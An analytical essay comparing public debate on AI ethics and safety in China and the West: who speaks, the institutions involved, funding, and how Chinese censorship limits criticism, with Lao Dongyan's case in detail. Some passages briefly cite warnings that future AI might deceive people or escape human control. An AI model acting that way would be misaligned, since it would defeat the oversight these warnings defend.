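# Public debate on AI ethics and safety in China and in Western countries: who speaks, what can be said, and what it changes

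## What do "AI ethics" and "AI safety" mean in each debate, and what would make a debate open?

AI ethics and AI safety are two names for work on the harms that artificial intelligence may do and how to prevent them. In China and in Western countries (here mainly the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom), researchers, companies, officials, journalists and citizens argue about both. People in both places worry about biased algorithms, leaked personal data, faked videos, lost jobs, AI-assisted hacking and systems that escape human control. The debates differ in how people group these worries, which ones they put first, and what they risk by raising them.

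### One Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese word behind most official uses of "AI safety" is *anquan* (安全), which covers both safety, the absence of accidents and harm, and security, protection against enemies. It can describe a well-built car, a guarded bank or a government that nobody can overthrow. Translators have to choose between the two English words, and their choice shapes what an English reader expects to find. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, used the milder word in the English title of its guidance for developers, *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), though "security" would have been just as correct. When DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and other Chinese companies signed a pledge on testing their models in December 2024, they used both words in the English version.

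The political part of anquan comes from Xi Jinping's "holistic approach to national security", a doctrine under which officials treat military, economic, technological, cultural and political security as parts of one whole and rank them. The instruction to put political security first is a section heading in a government white paper, 国务院新闻办公室's *新时代的中国国家安全* (2025) (the State Council Information Office's "China's National Security in the New Era"). Political security means the Communist Party's hold on government, the socialist system, and the ideology that supports both. An official who left the political system out of a list of AI's anquan risks would be omitting the highest priority.

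This usage is older than chatbots. CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, published a white paper on AI and anquan in 2018. Triolo and Stix's *Chinese Thinking on AI Security in Comparative Context* opened an online symposium on the white paper in early 2019, where the security analyst Elsa Kania pointed out that its researchers had counted AI's effect on public opinion among the dangers to the state. Academics write in the same way. 张 and 徐, in *人工智能影响政治安全的逻辑及其风险治理* (Zhang and Xu, on AI and political security), warn that AI may turn some users away from mainstream ideology and weaken the public's identification with the political system.

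### The minister's six risks

In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI in a magazine of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content. Chen's ministry is China's civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence service. The essay names six principal risks, which a Chinese finance site reproduced in 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026):

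- Political security. Hostile forces use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk.
- Cyberattack. Chen named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new stage in which AI finds and exploits software flaws on an industrial scale.
- Espionage and leaks. Foreign agencies gather Chinese data with AI tools, Chinese users type sensitive material into foreign products, and strangers can take over devices through popular open-source agents.
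- Technological monopoly. Certain countries use export controls, industry standards and closed software to hold others back, in the name of national security.
- Social governance. Opaque algorithms and poisoned data can magnify prejudice, misuse of personal information can destroy users' trust, and nobody knows whom to hold responsible for an automated decision.
- War. Whoever has the better algorithms sees and strikes more accurately; Chen's example was the conflict of the United States and Israel with Iran.

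A Western reader would class the fifth item as AI ethics and much of the second as AI safety. The fourth looks like a trade grievance. The first resembles a concern in Western writing on disinformation, but Western writers mostly ask whether fake content damages citizens' ability to choose a government, while Chen asks whether it damages the government. The six items do not include loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

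This list is only one official version of anquan, whose contents vary with the speaker's job. An intelligence minister can be expected to begin with enemies. Twelve days earlier, Wang Lihong, a CAC official, had given reporters a different list of five risks, which a news site carried in a report credited to 界面, *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). Wang began with the unreliability of the technology itself, including bias picked up from training data. The other four were models that change the balance in hacking and show signs of extreme loss of control, autonomous agents, misuse (including harm to research ethics and employment), and foreign "technological hegemony". Wang's list has no separate entry for the political system, although Wang did mention illegal content and the infiltration of foreign values through training data. Both officials count American export controls as an AI safety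 risk, which few Western lists would do.

Western analysts disagree about how closely the Chinese and Western meanings of "AI safety" match. Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, see Chinese policy and companies moving towards international concerns about catastrophic risk, and Singer cites the December 2024 pledge as evidence. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and official language, thinks this reading is too hopeful. Colville's main evidence is a 2025 standard for generative AI, which ten of the pledge's 17 signatories helped to draft. Its list of 31 risks begins with violations of "core socialist values". The standard is good evidence of companies' priorities, since they have to satisfy the regulator before they can launch a chatbot. It is weaker evidence about whether they meant the pledge, because a firm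 can filter political content to satisfy the CAC and also test whether its models help with weapons. Colville also grants that some of the 31 risks match international ones.

### Two fields in the West, and whether China has them

Researchers writing in English usually separate AI ethics from AI safety. Ethics covers harms that systems already in use do to people: biased decisions, loss of privacy, exploited or displaced labour, and automated judgements that nobody is accountable for. Safety covers the misuse of powerful models and loss of control. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces safety to philosophical writing on human extinction by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, which was later turned into a list of engineering problems. It traces ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. The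 paper describes safety researchers as concerned with control and ethics researchers as concerned with justice.

Many ethicists argue that talk of future catastrophe draws money and attention away from people whom AI harms today, most of them already badly off. Safety researchers complain in turn that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" give engineers little to build. To measure how separate the two camps are, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and filtered them, by keywords and then with a language model, down to 6,442. Of these, 2,874 used only safety terms, 2,959 used only ethics terms, and 609 used both. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one camp.

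However, about half of the same authors (51 per cent) had a record that mixed both vocabularies, which fits poorly with the idea of two completely separate camps. Roytburg and Miller also sorted people by vocabulary, not by country, and researchers in China publish heavily at these conferences. They measured a split in English-language computer science, and we can only assume that it describes the wider Western debate.

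Chinese official texts do not separate AI ethics from AI safety in this way. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has a clause on AI that 邹 (2026) quotes in full in *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展*. In a single sentence, the clause commits the state to funding research, building computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms and strengthening safety supervision. Xi also raised ethics and safety together at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, asking how people should live with thinking machines, how to guarantee anquan when algorithms take part in decisions, and how governance can keep up when technology challenges ethics. This passage opens 人民日报's *以系统思维筑牢智能时代网络安全人民防线* (2026), an article in the Party newspaper People's Daily. 新华社's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), by reporters for the state news agency, places biased algorithms, invasions of privacy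 and the need for human control under the formula "safe, reliable and controllable".

These texts instead weigh development against anquan. Zou Xuegeng (邹), who teaches law in Beijing, spends most of the article on this balance, arguing that rules that are too strict would cripple useful products and rules that are too loose would leave face-swapping fraud unchecked. The texts group ethics with anquan. Ethics also has its own documents, including an international action plan on AI ethics that appeared at the Shanghai conference, and partly its own offices, since the science ministry has led on research ethics. China therefore has both vocabularies, without a visible feud between them at the official level. But official texts are written to smooth over quarrels, so they don't show how Chinese scholars and engineers talk to one another.

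The debates also differ in what "ethics" covers. Justin Sherman, another contributor to the 2019 symposium, called it inaccurate to say that China had no regard for AI ethics, because CAICT's researchers had written about flawed models and biased data much as Western researchers do. Maarten Van Horenbeeck noted that the same CAICT white paper discussed privacy in terms of leaked data, but did not address mass collection or which uses of AI are acceptable at all. Chen's six risks, seven years later, have a similar gap. They include foreign spies stealing citizens' private data and careless data handling that loses users' trust, but no wrongdoing by the Chinese state. Many Western ethicists treat government surveillance as a central case.

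### The official bodies

Four Chinese institutions come up again and again in this debate. None has an exact Western twin.

| Chinese body | What it does | Nearest Western counterparts |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Regulates online content; assesses and registers generative AI services before public launch, a step known as filing | Ofcom in the UK for online content; the European Commission's AI Office for the most capable models |
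| TC260 | Writes standards and frameworks for cybersecurity and AI safety | The standards institute NIST in the US; the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in Europe |
| CAICT | Tests AI models and publishes policy reports for the industry ministry | The UK's AI Security Institute; the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| The science ministry's expert committee on AI governance | Advises on principles; issued governance principles in 2019 and an ethics code in 2021 | The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, active from 2018 to 2020 |

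The CAC is the hardest to match with a Western counterpart. It is both a government regulator and the office of a Party commission, and no Western regulator checks a chatbot's political answers before the public may use it. CAICT's role is easier to recognise. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* ("Research report on AI safety governance", 2026), which is typical of its work, offers companies a framework for action and presents safety as the core of a "development flywheel". The British and American institutes focus more narrowly on severe risks. Both had "Safety" in their names until 2025, when the British government changed the word to "Security" and announced that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, so English usage is less settled than the contrast with anquan might suggest.

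Who takes part in a debate matters as much as what function it serves. The EU's expert group had 52 members from companies, universities and non-governmental organisations (NGOs), and its draft ethics guidelines drew more than 500 public submissions. According to Triolo and Stix, one of the major differences was that China lacked true NGOs that could join such discussions, so government would be involved by definition. They also found no Chinese regulator clearly in charge of the subject in 2019, but the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has since taken that role for AI services open to the public.

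### Four tests of openness

People who call a debate "open" or "closed" often have different things in mind. Four questions separate them.

- Who may speak? This includes legal permission and also practical access: whether independent groups can exist, raise money and find a platform.
- What may be said? Governments limit speech by law and censorship, employers by contract. An American engineer whom no official would dare to silence may have signed a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticism of the employer. Self-censorship, leaving something unsaid for fear of punishment or loss, belongs here as well.
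- What information do speakers have? A critic who cannot see test results, incident reports or court papers can only argue in general terms.
- Can speech move a decision? Officials may publish a draft rule, collect comments and change nothing. They may also change a rule after a private word from an adviser whom the public never hears.

A debate can be open in some respects and closed in others, within one country or even one episode. The 500 submissions on the EU guidelines show that outsiders could speak, but not that the submissions changed the text. A Chinese professor may publish freely on biased hiring software and be listened to by the ministry that drafts the rules, yet have no access to the data of the companies that sell the software. A single score of openness would hide these differences.

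### Who carries the Chinese debate into English

Few Western readers follow the Chinese debate in Chinese, so most depend on what others choose to report or translate. Three English accounts of minister Chen's essay, each accurate as far as it goes, emphasized different things. Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026) led with the threat to China's political, economic and social stability and with Beijing's refusal to slow down. The state-run China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) led with Chen's call for a system of prevention. It kept his remark about hostile forces but dropped the names of the American models, the war with Iran, and the whole passage on opaque and biased algorithms. Cowhig's *2026* (2026), a post on a one-person translation blog, contains a translation of much of the essay, under an introduction about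 ideology, weapons and espionage.

Translators like Cowhig choose what to translate, and a security ministry text is an easier choice than a dull paper on data labelling. Participants in the debate have different reasons to be selective. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on frontier AI safety (severe risks from the most capable models), publishes some of the most detailed English surveys of the field in China. It also convenes Chinese and foreign experts and depends on the goodwill of both, so it has reason to report shared concerns fully and say little about censorship. The circle is also small. Colville notes that two contributors to the 2025 standard had written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan.

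Rights advocates raise issues that participants tend to leave out, but they also have gaps of their own. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, shows that China's proposals for global AI governance give non-governmental groups little attention and contain no commitments on freedom of expression or access to information. Wang relies mostly on diplomatic documents, which are good evidence of what the government wants from other states but much weaker evidence of what a researcher in Shanghai can publish.

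Silence is harder to interpret than any of these. When no Chinese criticism of a policy turns up, people may agree with the policy, may not care, may have kept quiet, or may have written something that a censor removed. Western silence is also ambiguous, because people may be bound by confidentiality agreements that don't show up in a newspaper archive. Companies and well-funded advocacy groups in the West also publish so much that their views are easily mistaken for the public's.

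## Who takes part, and where can they speak?

Most Chinese organisations that publish on AI ethics or safety answer to a ministry, a city government or a state university, which can close them. Western organisations depend on a wider mix of funders (investors, foundations, union members, taxpayers) who often disagree with one another. In both places, whom an organisation will criticise in public depends largely on who oversees or funds it.

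### Chinese institutions and their patrons

The ministries' own think tanks are the closest to the government. The industry ministry's CAICT writes reports that can be hard to tell from government work. According to the translator's introduction to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, the report's four authors were affiliated with CAICT, an industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. For such institutes, criticising a ministry in public would mean criticising their employer, but they do criticise companies. One state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

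Professors bring many policy ideas to China's leaders. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes them as advisers with technical knowledge and foreign contacts who work in universities whose presidents are generally Party officials. Tsinghua University in Beijing has two of the best-known centres. Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet, leads the Institute for AI International Governance. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, leads the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). CISS says it has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings Institution in Washington.

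CISS's donor appeal, *Support Us*, describes the centre as a think tank that "operates primarily with social donations", meaning money from outside the state budget. Donors can receive strategic advice, seats at seminars and an office named after them. Despite its private funding, CISS remains within the state because it is part of a public university.

Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG) has a more visible official patron, the Shanghai city government, which it credits with "strong support". CGAIG opened at the city's AI conference in July 2025. Two months later it organised a seminar with the research arm of The Paper, a state-owned Shanghai news outlet. CGAIG's *New Trends in Global AI Innovation Governance* (2025) records that officials took part. Scholars get a hearing at a seminar like this, but they share the room with people they might want to criticise.

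Shanghai AI Laboratory, another state-backed body, builds large models and tests other developers' models. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Paul Triolo calls it perhaps the most technically capable evaluator in the country, partly because it trains such models itself. But he finds little public evidence that it can demand access to a rival's model before release, or that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval. The laboratory also has good reasons to soften any criticism of the companies it tests, because it competes with them and needs their cooperation.

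Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, runs several institutes. Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* lists an ethics centre, a Center for Long-term AI, a Beijing laboratory for "Safe AI and Superalignment" and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, as well as seats on national and United Nations committees. A Beijing city bureau supervises the last of these institutes, which also has corporate partners, according to Beijing Normal University. These ties have not stopped Zeng from warning the UN Security Council that advanced AI could lead to human extinction.

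Concordia AI is the hardest to classify. Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) describes it as independent, and GovAI's *Brian Tse* calls it a social enterprise, roughly a business with a public purpose. Its legal form matters because a Chinese NGO normally needs an official sponsor to register and a company does not, although the authorities can withdraw a company's licence. It is less clear who funds Concordia's work. Its founder, Brian Tse, advises WAIC, sits on an industry alliance's safety committee and is an expert for a national science think tank. Concordia still grades companies' models in public. In August 2026 it reported in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

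### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Several of these institutions also belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. It first appeared publicly at a side event of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* sorts the founding members into universities and research institutes, state-backed laboratories, and government think tanks. Zeng's institute at the Academy of Sciences is a member, but his Beijing safety institute is not on the list in DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025).

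After Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in late 2023, groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed to become the Chinese version, and websites appeared claiming that title. Singer and colleagues think that making CnAISDA a network spared the government from choosing among them. It also meant that Chinese developers did not face a new examiner, because CnAISDA does not test models itself, although some of its members do. Its main job is to represent China abroad.

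In October 2025 the same authors wrote in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese, and that its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua. Such a body could lapse without being formally closed if its members stopped taking part. In July 2025 an official of the state planning agency had said that its founders acted "with the support of the government", which was the first public confirmation of official backing, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025).

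Triolo thinks foreigners asked the wrong question when they kept asking where China's safety institute was, because a network of specialised organisations already does much of such an institute's work. That seems a fair description of the testing. But it is still unclear who would publish a result that embarrassed a national champion, and an association without staff is unlikely to do so.

### WAIC, on stage and after hours

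CnAISDA's main platform in China is WAIC. In 2025 it ran the conference's first plenary on safety, a three-hour session with officials, foreign laureates and directors of state think tanks. The rest of the programme changed less. Concordia AI counted 16 forums on safety and governance among more than 100, up from 15 the year before.

Xi Jinping gave the keynote at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in July 2026, according to *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). According to *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2026), 1,568 experts took part, including 432 foreign speakers, along with official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations. In-person visits passed 400,000, according to *At World AI Forum, Four Signs China's AI Industry Is Growing Up* in Sixth Tone, a state-owned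 English-language magazine.

What people say depends on the setting. Samm Sacks, a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, heard officials and academics use careful language on the main stage. Smaller forums discussed specific questions, such as whether AI agents should bear legal liability and whether a humanoid robot should carry an identity number for life. In 2025 Concordia and several universities and think tanks held a workshop on AI emergencies under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Sixth Tone describes late-night gatherings of young founders where almost any topic was open, though the topics it names are agents, robots and productivity tools.

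Speakers can give alarming warnings even on the main stage. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, told the 2024 conference that if people did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated". But neither Concordia's long account of 2025 nor the DigiChina contributors' accounts of 2026 mention anyone who used the platform to criticise the Chinese government's use of AI.

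### Committees, closed reports and public platforms

A Chinese scientist who wants to change policy may have more influence in a private briefing than in a conference speech. Zheng Nanning, a former university president, briefed the Politburo, the Party's top 24 officials, in April 2025. It was their first meeting devoted to AI since 2018, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. In July, Zheng warned at WAIC that AI in charge of its own training could escape human control. It is not public whether the Politburo had heard the same warning. Think tanks and state-media journalists also write *neican* (内参), internal reports that circulate only among officials. Authors can be franker in these reports than in published work, but outsiders cannot check or rebut what they write.

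Standards work is slightly easier to follow. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory chairs a new working group on AI safety, with deputies from CAICT, the national computer emergency team, a police ministry institute and a state security-testing centre. Companies help write Chinese standards, but this leadership includes no company or consumer group. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes TC260 as the body through which the CAC keeps its influence, while intense academic debate seems to have limited effect on policy.

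Several academics have published complete draft AI laws, and one updated draft added protection for whistleblowers. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*, Zhang Linghan, the lead author of one such draft, wrote in People's Daily and Legal Daily that the government's approach to an AI law was evolving rather than stalling. Legislators and political advisers can submit proposals at their yearly meetings in March. Some of them run technology companies. Lei Jun, the founder of Xiaomi and a member of the national legislature, called in 2025 for stricter rules on AI face-swapping and voice imitation.

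Ordinary citizens can respond to public consultations, such as the one on the AI ethics rules that Geopolitechs translated in *China releases draft technology ethics*. Chinese ministries seldom publish the comments they receive, so a commenter there cannot easily show that officials ignored a popular objection. The European Commission usually posts comments online.

Most open argument takes place on commercial platforms, with articles on WeChat accounts, long replies on the question-and-answer site Zhihu, and short posts on Weibo. The platforms' owners must follow the CAC's rules and can delete posts or suspend accounts. Some platform executives also advise on AI. Weibo's chief operating officer is a vice-chair of the AI committee of the World Internet Conference, a state-backed forum, according to its *AI Technology Trends and Inclusive Development* (2026). The committee's safety programme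 has some involvement from outside China, as the forum's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* lists a Cambridge academic alongside state institutes and Alibaba Cloud staff.

### Western participants

Western participants are easier to tell apart by who pays them.

| Participant | Who pays | Who can stop it | Whom it has pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Investors, customers | Owners; courts and regulators in part | Governments: Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry self-regulator for the US |
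| State safety institutes | Taxpayers | The government of the day | Companies, by testing their models for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons |
| Universities | Governments, students, donors, companies | Funders can end a project | Companies: Stanford-led researchers graded their transparency in December 2025 |
| Nonprofits | Foundations, members | Donors, by leaving | EU: more than 100 groups opposed the Commission's plan to loosen digital rules in November 2025 |
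| Unions | Members | Members, within labour law | UK: actors in the union Equity backed refusing digital scans in December 2025 |
| Parents | Themselves, donors, lawyers working for a share | A judge can dismiss the case | US: Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over their son's suicide |
| News media | Readers, advertisers, owners | Owners | Meta: Reuters revealed its internal chatbot rules in August 2025 |
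| Protesters | Donors | Police can restrict a march | UK: PauseAI demonstrated at Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025 |

A person can take the same complaint to more than one of these channels. Matthew Raine sued in August 2025 and testified before a Senate subcommittee in September, with reporters in the room. Advocacy groups also criticise institutions in their own countries. Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China's State-Backed AI Labs* (2025) publicised a report on joint research, some of it paid for with American and British public money, between Chinese laboratories with ties to surveillance and universities including MIT, Stanford and Oxford.

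Researchers argue with each other on forums such as LessWrong, often under pseudonyms, and sign open letters. Chinese scientists also sign such letters. In Shanghai in 2025, Yao, Xue and Fu joined foreign colleagues in signing a statement that called for global red lines and warned that future AI might deceive people and escape their control. A warning addressed to the whole world is safer to sign than a complaint about one's own government.

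The independence of Western nonprofits can depend on very few donors. Epoch AI's *Funders* shows that the research group has received more than $34 million since March 2025 from one foundation, Coefficient Giving, including $22.7 million in October 2026. The foundation's main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Other groups set different limits on their funding. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Funding partnerships* states that it takes only charitable money but works in partnership with AI laboratories. In *Our funding*, the European think tank CFG rules out "primary funding" from governments or companies, which leaves room for smaller sums. Losing a large donor could quickly shrink any of these groups, though they could look for another.

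Some roles exist only in China or only in the West. China has no legal trade union outside the Party-led federation and no digital-rights organisation that campaigns against ministries. Western officials receive confidential advice, but they have no close equivalent of the *neican* system, in which news agencies send China's leaders reports that they do not publish. In China, a police research institute also helps lead work on AI safety standards, which would be unusual in Britain or the EU.

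### Is independent pressure missing in China?

Yaqiu Wang, a human rights researcher, thinks these gaps explain why the Chinese debate looks so calm. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, grants that Chinese users complain online about fraud, bad products and lost jobs. But she says China lacks an independent ecosystem of rights groups, unions, environmentalists, parents' advocates, investigative journalists and public-interest lawyers who can openly challenge "the state and major technology companies together". She blames the government's campaign since 2012 against independent NGOs, rights lawyers and labour activists.

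There are partial exceptions. Concordia publishes unflattering results about companies' models, though it does not campaign against the state. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, challenged the state over facial recognition in Beijing's subway and later over a proposed national internet identity. But she spoke as an individual, and Wang reports that the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. Courts offer another way to object, at least for individuals in disputes with companies. In 2019 Guo Bing, a law lecturer, sued a Hangzhou wildlife park over compulsory face scans, and more recently a Chinese court ruled that a company could not lawfully dismiss a worker because AI had taken over the job.

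Wang's claim still holds, because it is about organisations, and none of these exceptions is an independent organisation that openly presses both targets. She has not searched systematically for small groups, and some may well exist, but a group that has to stay hidden is not the open challenge she means. Her account is weaker on the experts. She writes that their advice never forms an independent centre of pressure, which is probably right. But the scholars who draft whole laws and the scientists who brief the Politburo may have more influence than many Western campaigners with a legal right to protest, although the Chinese experts keep that influence only as long as officials want to listen.

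## What cannot be said about AI in China, and how is the limit enforced?

China limits what people can say about AI through general rules on online content, which cover an essay on facial recognition in the same way as a post about unpaid wages. No published rule lists forbidden opinions about AI. Private companies do most of the enforcement.

### Platforms answer for what their users write

A CAC regulation in force since March 2020 lists 11 kinds of illegal information, including content that endangers national security, spreads rumours or defames people, and nine kinds of "undesirable" information. Platforms that find such material must act at once, keep a record and report to the authorities. anoni.net's *中國數字時代 404 文庫 2026 年 9 月收錄的被刪文章* (2026), a digest of news on Chinese censorship, reports that a search of the regulation's full text found no duty to notify the author and no right to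 object.

Authors may soon get a little more recourse. In July 2026 the CAC opened for comment a draft revision of a separate regulation. The draft would require platforms to accept appeals and provide human customer service, and the largest platforms would have 24 hours to handle an appeal. It would also require platforms to delete or block offending content, cut links to it, and restrict or close the accounts behind it.

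The CAC also pressures platforms to comply. In 2025 its local branches summoned 5,811 websites and platforms for talks, issued 1,646 warnings and fined 521 operators, according to MLex's *China's cyberspace regulator details expansive 2025 internet-enforcement drive* (2026). These totals include cases about data security and personal information, so they overstate the pressure over speech. A draft cybercrime law would add penalties for individuals. Human Rights Watch (2026) warns that the law would make it easier for police and other authorities to cut off people's communication services and stop them from leaving the country in cybercrime-related cases.

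A platform can be fined for leaving a forbidden post online but usually faces no penalty for removing a harmless one, so the safe choice is to delete too much. In July 2026, the platform QQ Space apparently blocked a Communist Youth League video celebrating the Party's 105th anniversary, on suspicion of violating national policies. Human Rights in China's monthly digital rights report (HRIC, 2026) records the episode and the sarcasm it provoked.

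### What an instruction looks like

Standing rules can't cover every day's news in advance, so officials also send editors instructions. ChinaFile's *Censoring the News Before It Happens* (2013) gives some subtle examples, in which website editors were told to play down stories about Kim Jong-un's facelift, or to run the story of a deputy mayor's embezzlement without a comment box. But in a review of 2017 for the American rights group Freedom House, Cook reported that the vast majority of more than 500 leaked directives called for "negative" steps, such as deleting an article or not sending a reporter.

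In June 2026 the California-based archive China Digital Times put online a much more detailed set of 718 directives to the video platform LeTV, dated from 2 March 2017 to 10 March 2020. According to Radio Free Asia's *乐视流出档案披露中国网络审查细节* (2026), many of them required LeTV to supply figures. Its reviewers had to count what they had deleted after publication separately from what their filters had blocked beforehand.

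The directives divided each sensitive subject into fixed categories. For Xi Jinping, these included information about him and his relatives, talk linking him to policies or senior appointments, veiled references to him in discussions of other news, his trips abroad, and reposts of foreign articles. For Tibet, they included separatism, "illegal gatherings" and software for getting around China's internet blocks. In a directive of 1 January 2019, the platform was asked how many posts offering such software to people in Xinjiang it had deleted or filtered.

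Some directives also required regular reports with samples, screenshots and details of who had posted the material. A former employee of a Chinese platform told Radio Free Asia that companies turn each demand into keywords, guidance for human reviewers or a special clean-up. In her view, the reporting requirements mean that censors also track who spoke, how widely a post spread and how large the discussion grew. Users see only that a post is gone and may not know that there is a file about it.

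The files come from one video company and end before chatbots existed in their present form. Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government, highlights topics from them that include disgraced celebrities, human rights lawyers, the Hong Kong protests and the first weeks of Covid-19, but not AI. The files are good evidence of how an instruction works, but they don't show whether officials ever sent a similar one about AI.

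### From the filter to the employer

AI systems do much of the initial screening of text, pictures and video. They flag what looks suspicious, and human reviewers decide the doubtful cases. Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, describes a WeChat user who joked to a colleague about Xi and immortality after a live microphone picked up Xi and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150 in September 2025. The message stayed on the user's desktop but vanished from his phone and never reached the colleague.

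Nathan Law, an exiled Hong Kong activist, finds some hope in the fact that these filters have few examples to learn from when people avoid a subject or write about it in puns and homophones. This probably helps people joking about immortality more than it helps critics of AI policy, because a legal argument against facial recognition eventually has to name the technology.

Articles that pass the filters may still disappear after publication. China Digital Times' *【404文库】中国数字时代2026年11月404文章统计* (2026), a monthly count of deleted articles, lists 39 for November 2026 and 2,785 in the whole archive. The main topics that month were a man sentenced after demanding unpaid wages, a detention by police from another province, and the suicide of an associate professor. AI was not among them. This is only weak evidence that censors are less concerned about AI, because the archive's editors save what they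 happen to find, mostly from WeChat. They also record that a link is dead without knowing who removed the article or why. A few authors probably deleted their own articles under pressure.

A platform can also mute the author's account for a fixed period or close it. If the author works for a state institution, as professors at public universities do, officials can put pressure on the employer. In March 2019 Tsinghua University banned the law professor Xu Zhangrun from teaching and put him under investigation after he wrote essays against Party policy and Xi Jinping. *What Does the Punishment of a Prominent Scholar Mean for Intellectual Freedom* (ChinaFile, 2019) discusses how this would affect other scholars. Seven months after the ban, one of Xu's colleagues in the law school published her own attack on a government plan.

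### Lao Dongyan, 2019 to 2025

That colleague was Lao Dongyan, who teaches criminal law. On 31 October 2019 she posted an essay on her public WeChat account, *The hidden worries of facial recognition technology* (Lao, 2019), against the Beijing subway's plan to screen passengers by their faces. She pointed out that the subway had held a hearing before it changed its fares, but none before collecting biometric data. She added that nobody had said what criteria it would use to sort passengers, although even the criteria for sorting rubbish have to be clear. She also doubted that scanning would speed up the queues, and thought speed would be a poor justification even if it did.

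Lao wrote that she would lose some money at most if a company misused her data, but might lose her job, her freedom or her life if public authorities did. She asked the standing committee of the national legislature to review whether the plan was legitimate. Guangming, a state-run news site, had also just published a commentary comparing facial recognition to the ancient punishment of tattooing criminals. Later reports on Lao's deleted posts don't list this essay among them.

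By 2022 censors were reacting much faster. On 29 January Lao complained on Weibo that officials were using the pandemic as a pretext for controlling people with technology, from facial recognition to limits on social media. The post was gone within 20 minutes, according to the Indian think tank CCAS. In May she objected to Beijing's use of health data to track residents, writing "I'm human, not a zoo animal". Censors deleted that post on a Monday. Two days later she published two more and tagged the country's highest court and highest prosecutor. Radio Free Asia's *Chinese censors delete post hitting out at mass, high-tech pandemic surveillance* reports the deletion but no action against the new posts.

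They did not last long either. In September 2022, a month before a Party congress, followers found Lao's whole Weibo account empty. It had more than 400,000 followers. Chen, in *Another China policy critic vanishes from social media ahead of party congress*, could not establish who had emptied it, and Lao declined to comment. She may have done it herself, whether or not someone pressured her.

Lao was back on Weibo by the summer of 2024, with about 800,000 followers. On 26 July the police ministry and the CAC published a draft plan for a national internet ID. Users would register with their identity card and a face scan, then receive a number and a certificate for logging in to many apps. Officials said this would protect privacy because companies would hold less personal data. Lao compared the plan to the health codes of the pandemic and warned that going online could become "a privilege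 that requires permission to enjoy".

Pro-government accounts attacked her, and Weibo removed the post and muted her for 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *China censors online criticism of digital ID plan*, which cites the South China Morning Post for the details. CHRD and ARTICLE 19's *China's Draft Internet ID Measure Threatens to Tighten Online Censorship* (2025), a statement by two human rights organisations, describes a philosophy professor who permanently lost his Weibo account over a critical essay. Weibo also blocked searches for "national Internet ID". The Standard's *China's proposal to create a cyber-ID system faces criticism* noted that much of the criticism remained online only abroad, on X and on Free Weibo, a site that saves deleted posts.

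The government invited public comment on the draft until 25 August, but HRIC (2024) reported as early as 6 August that experts' posts had been deleted. Citizens could still write to the ministries, but other citizens could not read those letters, so critics lost the chance to persuade one another. More than 80 apps began trials of the system within days of the draft's release. The government issued the final rules in May 2025.

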